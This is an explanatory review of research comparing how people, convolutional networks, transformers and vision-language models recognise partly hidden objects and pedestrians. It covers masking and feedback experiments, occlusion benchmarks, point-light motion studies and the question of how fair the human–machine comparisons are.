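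*Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* describes an experiment in which Kourtzi and Kanwisher scanned a brain area that responds to objects. The area's response normally weakens when the same object appears twice. Switching between an object behind bars and the same object in front of them didn't restore the response, which suggests that the area treats the two pictures as the same object.

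### The extra processing time

Signals from the eyes reach an area called V1 before they reach V2. In recordings described by *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion*, however, V2 neurons responded to occluded objects 30 milliseconds before V1 neurons did, which suggests that V2 was sending information back. Responses to occluded objects also came 55 milliseconds later than responses to visible ones. (A car at 50 km/h travels about three quarters of a metre in that time, so the delay is small compared with the time a driver needs to brake.)

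Recurrent processing includes feedback between brain areas and signals passed sideways within one area. Researchers try to interrupt it by showing a noise pattern, called a mask, straight after a picture. In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) showed 21 people pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles for 25 to 150 milliseconds. Some pictures showed the whole object and others showed only scattered patches of it. After each picture, people chose which of the five categories it belonged to.

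Without a mask, people were right 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible, and 59% of the time when about 10% was visible. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The mask affected accuracy for whole objects only at the shortest exposures, but sharply reduced it for partial ones. People did better when a black surface covered the missing parts than when the parts were absent, perhaps because they could see why there were gaps.

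*Beyond core object recognition* found a similar pattern in brain activity. A program used the magnetic fields of a person's brain to identify which object they were looking at. When the object was partly hidden, a mask made the program less accurate between 185 and 237 milliseconds after the picture appeared, but it made no significant difference when the object was uncovered.

Masking is indirect evidence for feedback, because partly hidden objects are harder to recognise anyway and any interruption might impair their recognition more. *A role for recurrent processing in object completion* (2014) argues that masks disrupt the first pass of signals through the brain only when they follow the picture much sooner than they did in its experiments. Tang and colleagues also found that masking impaired recognition more for pictures that produced slower brain responses. The correlation was 0.37,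 which accounts for only about 14% of the variation, though the measurements were noisy and came from different groups of people.

To test whether recurrence could produce the effect, Tang and colleagues added it to AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. AlexNet describes each picture with 4,096 numbers. The added stage, called a Hopfield network, repeatedly updates this list $h$:

$$h_{t+1}=f(Wh_t)$$

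The weights $W$ store the descriptions of whole objects, and $f$ limits every number to between −1 and 1. Suppose a toy version stores one object, described by the six numbers $p=(1,1,1,-1,-1,-1)$, with $W=pp^{\mathsf T}$. Covering part of the object flips the signs of the third and sixth numbers, so the network starts from $(1,1,-1,-1,-1,1)$. Multiplying this by $W$ gives $2p$, which $f$ reduces to $p$, so one step restores the whole description.

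The real version of the model reached 57% accuracy on the partial objects, significantly better than AlexNet alone. When the researchers fed it a mask after only two steps, its accuracy fell to 37%. People were still much better than the model at recognising faces, the only category that showed any part of a person.

### Recognising objects behind real obstacles

In *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) pasted animals, furniture and other objects over photographs of five kinds of vehicle, instead of using scattered patches, which look very little like a person behind a hedge. The pasted objects hid 60% to 80% of the vehicle in 77% of the 500 test images. Twenty-five people had unlimited time to type the name of the object inside a red box, without knowing that it would always be a vehicle.

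People scored 93.3% at recognising vehicles partly covered by pasted objects. The three standard networks scored between 50.0% and 62.6%, although they had recognised 90% to 95% of the same vehicles without the objects. AlexNet with a Hopfield network scored 46.0%. The researchers' own model, which located parts such as wheels and licence plates and then checked their arrangement, scored 67.0%.

The human score is probably too high. Zhu and colleagues removed 5,359 of the 25,000 answers because they fitted none of the five categories or more than one. The networks could not give such answers because they had to choose one of the five. If every removed answer counted as wrong, the human score would be about 73%. That would be unfair to the people, since nobody had told them the categories, but it shows that the true gap could be much smaller than the published one.

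All of these networks are now outdated. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, using video frames with real obstacles. The images covered 23 classes, mostly animals, and each was a crop around one object. Twenty people classified 200 images each, and the researchers excluded the two lowest scorers. The table shows the share of correct answers.

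| Observer | Not hidden | Up to half hidden | Over half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin with Mixup (transformer) | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| ResNeXt-50 (convolutional) | 79.9% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| VGG-16 (older convolutional) | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
| CompositionalNet (parts-based) | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

Swin is a transformer, a type of network that directly compares patches from different parts of an image. The gap between Swin and people on the most hidden objects was 2.8 points, or about five of the 184 test images at that level, so it could easily be chance. CompositionalNet, which was designed specifically to handle occlusion, did worst.

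Kassaw and colleagues conclude that hiding an object reduces every model's accuracy by about the same amount. But on the images people saw, the models lost between 6 and 24 points from the easiest level to the hardest. People lost 14.7 points and Swin with Mixup lost 16.8.

The networks still had trouble with objects behind fences or leaves, which matters for searches under trees. When an object showed only through small gaps in something nearer, their accuracy could fall much more than people's, especially for convolutional networks.

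The colour of the obstacle can also matter, though not in the same way for everyone. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, laid horizontal bars over 80 photographs of animals, electronic devices and other objects. The bars were black or a colour taken from either the object or the surrounding scene. People saw each picture for 150 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and then judged whether a second, uncovered picture showed the same kind of object.

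The 165 people included in the analysis were right 93.0% of the time without bars, 87.4% with black bars, 87.1% with object colours and 85.5% with scene colours. All three kinds of bar made people significantly less accurate. Among the three, only the difference between black and scene colours was statistically significant. Older convolutional networks showed the opposite pattern and did worst with black bars. Most transformers behaved more like people, though the differences were small.

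A test with black boxes may exaggerate how badly an older network would perform with a green hedge in a green garden. It can still be useful for comparing networks. Kassaw and colleagues found that models ranked in nearly the same order whether the obstacles were real objects, solid boxes or noise.

### Asking vision-language models about hidden parts

A vision-language model accepts pictures and answers questions about them in words. In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 22 such models on O-Bench, a benchmark of 4,588 multiple-choice questions about partly covered objects. They made the images by adding computer-generated obstacles to ordinary photographs. Three volunteers answered 500 questions each. The table gives the highest score any model achieved on each type of question.

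| Question | People | Best model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this object partly hide that one? | 97.0% | 84.5% | 50% |
| Is this object partly hidden? | 96.7% | 76.9% | 50% |
| What does the whole object look like? | 91.3% | 66.3% | 25% |
| What follows from its whole shape? | 84.0% | 51.1% | 25% |
| How much of it is hidden? | 79.0% | 32.5% | 25% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score of the models, 62.2, compared with 89.6 for people and 35 for guessing. Many models did little better than chance at telling whether an object was partly hidden, often because they answered "no" unless the evidence was obvious. The models averaged 57.3% at describing the whole object when less than a fifth of it was hidden, and 36.8% when at least two fifths was hidden.

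Answering these questions is a different task from detecting people. A detector can find the man behind the parked car without estimating how much of him is hidden, and a model that answers the question correctly when someone points him out could still miss him unprompted. Newer models have also replaced all 22, so the scores of those 22 are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *CAPTURe*, asked for a count instead. They placed a black box over part of a regular arrangement, such as rows of bread rolls, and asked how many objects there would be if the pattern continued behind the box. For a true count $y$ and an answer $\hat y$, the error is

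$$100\times\frac{|y-\hat y|}{|y|+|\hat y|}$$

and the final score is its average over all images. For example, answering 15 when there are 20 gives an error of about 14%. On 100 real photographs, people had an average error of 3.8% and GPT-4o, the best of the four models, had one of 14.1%.

Most of GPT-4o's error was present even when no objects were covered. On the full set of 924 photographs, its error was 13.3% without the box covering some of the objects and 14.8% with it. The box had a larger effect on Qwen2-VL, raising its error from 19.0% to 29.3%. Pothiraj and colleagues also found that the models improved when given the coordinates of the visible objects as text, which suggests that they have trouble counting in pictures. Giving them the coordinates of the hidden objects or filling in the covered area also helped.

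Researchers have tried making completion an explicit step. In *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (2026), a vision-language model first describes what the covered part should look like, and an image generator then draws it. A separate classifier recognised these completed objects better than objects completed by earlier methods. The test covered 80 kinds of object, including people, but the classifier received each object already cut out on a white background, so the object would still have had to be found first.

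### Movement, camouflage and people who stop

In experiments published in 1973, the psychologist Gunnar Johansson showed observers only a few bright dots attached to the main joints of a moving person. The observers recognised a person walking almost at once. *Detecting Biological Locomotion in Video* (2021) explains that people can perceive a living body's movement from such dots without seeing any outline, texture or colour.

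The usual explanation divides the movement of each dot into two parts. If $x_i$ is the position of dot $i$, then

$$x_i(t)=X(t)+r_i(t)$$

where $X$ is the movement of the whole body and $r_i$ is the movement of that joint relative to the body. As someone walks past, $X$ changes steadily while the wrists and ankles swing back and forth. The vertical acceleration of the feet seems to be an especially useful clue. When the person stands still, both parts stop changing and only the arrangement of the dots remains.

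*Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) notes that people can recognise an upright figure from a single frame if its limbs are extended. But a person standing with their arms at their sides forms a much less distinctive pattern.

A camouflaged hunter can be very hard to pick out from a bush until he takes a step, when the patches on his clothing move together and the leaves stay where they are. If he freezes, the boundary between him and the bush disappears again. Human vision therefore also loses information when a person stops, although it doesn't absorb the person into the background after a set number of frames, as background subtraction does. A moving observer recovers some of this information because nearer objects shift against more distant ones.

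Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, showed six vision-language models figures made of moving dots, taken from recordings of real people doing things such as walking, dancing and climbing. Given three possible answers, the models identified the action of a single person between 29% and 41% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. People scored 93%, but only two took the test.

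The models also received much less information than a normal video contains. Kadambi and colleagues gave them eight consecutive frames of 128 by 128 pixels from the middle of each recording. At 30 frames a second, eight frames would last about a quarter of a second, which is too short for one full step. This limited input may partly explain the models' low scores.

In the examples in *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, one version of Gemini mistook the figure for a constellation. Newer versions recognised a body, but every model shown failed when the picture was rotated by 20 degrees. A person on a slope or falling could easily be tilted that far.

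*Time Blindness* (2025) tested something closer to camouflage. Its videos contain words and shapes made of random noise. The noise inside a letter moves in one direction and the noise around it moves in another, so the letter can't be seen in a paused frame. People can read the words while the video plays, but the models could not. One gave the confident answer "GOOD", a word that didn't appear, and another produced a list of times in seconds.

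*Flow Snapshot Neurons in Action* (2024) presents neural networks that can generalise to this kind of biological motion, so the results above don't show that neural networks in general can't use movement. Most person detectors can't do this because they process each image separately.

### When people fail to see a pedestrian

The people in these experiments were paying attention, but drivers often aren't. Simons and Chabris (1999) asked people to count the passes in a video of a ball game, and about half failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the middle of the players. The person in the suit was moving and in plain view, so neither occlusion nor stillness can explain why viewers failed to notice.

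Crash researchers describe a collision as "looked but failed to see" when the driver reports having checked the road before driving into somebody's path. The driver may have glanced too briefly, or looked for cars and overlooked a pedestrian. But drivers may also misremember where they looked, or have a reason to say that they looked carefully.

Darkness is another common reason pedestrians are missed. In Wood, Tyrrell and Carberry (2005), drivers looking for pedestrians on a closed road at night recognised more of those with reflective strips on their joints than those in a reflective vest. The strips make a walker look something like Johansson's dots, so some of the benefit presumably disappears when the pedestrian stands still.

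Any comparison depends heavily on which human driver is used, because Waymo's model driver, Exponent's attentive driver and the distracted operator of the Tempe car would all react at different times. A camera system does not get distracted, but it can repeat the same error in every frame for as long as someone stays behind an obstacle.

### How fair are the comparisons?

None of these experiments tested people and a pedestrian detector on the same half-hidden pedestrians in a street. Tang and colleagues used faces but no bodies, and Zhu and colleagues used only vehicles. The two vision-language benchmarks cover everyday scenes and patterned objects. Kadambi and colleagues showed whole people, but only as dots with nothing in front of them. Gilroy and colleagues used photographs of people with up to 99% of the body hidden, but their benchmark compares detectors only with one another.

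Viewing time greatly affects the result. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, people had unlimited time to examine each fragment, while a 150-millisecond picture followed by a mask allows little more than a glance. Drivers usually have an amount of time between these two extremes. A network in these experiments usually gets one picture and one attempt, whereas a car's detector gets many frames.

People also have a lifetime of experience with partly hidden things. Tang and colleagues tried to rule out the effect of this experience by testing people on unfamiliar shapes, which they still recognised from small fragments. But these people had seen many other things behind obstacles, whereas Zhu and colleagues trained their networks for the task only on uncovered vehicles. A pedestrian detector trained on thousands of half-hidden people might do better than these networks.

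Scores from tests with different numbers of options aren't directly comparable either. If people either recognise an object or guess at random, the share $k$ that they really recognise is

$$k=\frac{p-g}{1-g}$$

where $p$ is their accuracy and $g$ the chance of guessing correctly. Tang and colleagues' 59% with five options corresponds to 49% recognised. The 85.5% in the experiment by King and colleagues had only two options, so it corresponds to 71%. Their networks had to choose from 1,000 labels instead, so the raw scores can't show whether people or networks did better.

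Naming an object is easier than open search, even with 1,000 labels to choose from, because every picture contains an object to name. A driver doesn't get a red box around the place where a child might be. A detector has to reject thousands of empty boxes in each image, and in Miller and colleagues' analysis, most misses were objects that the detector had scored as background, a kind of failure that a recognition test can't measure. In the search photographs described earlier, people did have to look for small figures themselves, and a detector found more of them than experts did.

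Averages also don't show which objects each observer misses. Suppose a driver and a braking system each miss 20% of half-hidden pedestrians. Together they will miss 4% if their misses are independent, but 20% if they miss exactly the same people. A machine that is slightly worse than people on average could therefore be more useful than a better one if it misses different pedestrians from the driver.

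Some people also perform worse than the average. Kassaw and colleagues reasonably removed their two weakest observers because they wanted to estimate the best possible performance, but a comparison with drivers on the road should still include those who are tired or inattentive.

### Do machines lack structure or training?

Some researchers think machines lack a mechanism people have, such as feedback, knowledge of how parts fit together, or a representation of the hidden portion. Others expect larger networks and better training data to bring machines up to human performance.

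The evidence for feedback is stronger in the brain than in machines. Adding a Hopfield network helped AlexNet with scattered patches, but it did not help with real obstacles in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. It did raise accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% in their check with plain masks, so a programming mistake is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement. Tang and colleagues accept that a network without feedback could do the same work. If the number of recurrent steps is fixed, each step can become an extra layer, although the network then needs more units and weights.

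Experiments with parts-based models have produced conflicting results. Zhu and colleagues' model beat the standard networks, but CompositionalNet, a different design based on the same general idea, came last in Kassaw and colleagues' later comparison. They suggest that it did poorly on their more varied scenes and objects. A model that can locate the licence plate on a bus may have much more trouble with a curled-up cat, and people also change shape.

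Swin's near-human score is the best evidence that recognition doesn't require brain-like feedback or hand-built knowledge of parts. It is less convincing evidence that data alone is enough, because all the networks in that comparison had first trained on the same large photo collection, and Swin's design let it learn more from those photographs. Its ability to compare distant patches is arguably a structural advantage, since it can relate a visible head directly to visible feet when a car door hides the body between them.

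Making models larger hasn't been enough to match people on questions about hidden parts. Liu and colleagues found that the InternVL3 model's score rose from 46.0 to 51.2 when it grew from 14 billion to 38 billion adjustable parameters, but a version with 78 billion scored 51.0. Three other models each scored about 5 points higher when they could reason at length before answering. The best model was still 27 points behind people. These models are from 2025, so the plateau may not have lasted.

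When King and colleagues trained a small network on images partly covered by patches of colour taken from the picture, its accuracy on similarly covered images rose from 61.6% to 65.7%, about the same as the original network's accuracy on uncovered images. But each patch covered only a sixteenth of the image, so the experiment doesn't show that the same training would work for a person who is 70% hidden.

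The evidence suggests that better training data helps detectors find partly hidden pedestrians more than a design made for occlusion does. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' tests, a hidden ankle raised the miss rate far less for Cascade R-CNN, which was trained on several datasets, than for MGAN, which was designed for occlusion. The two detectors also differ in other ways, so a fairer test would train both designs on the same images, then test them and human observers on the same partly hidden pedestrians.
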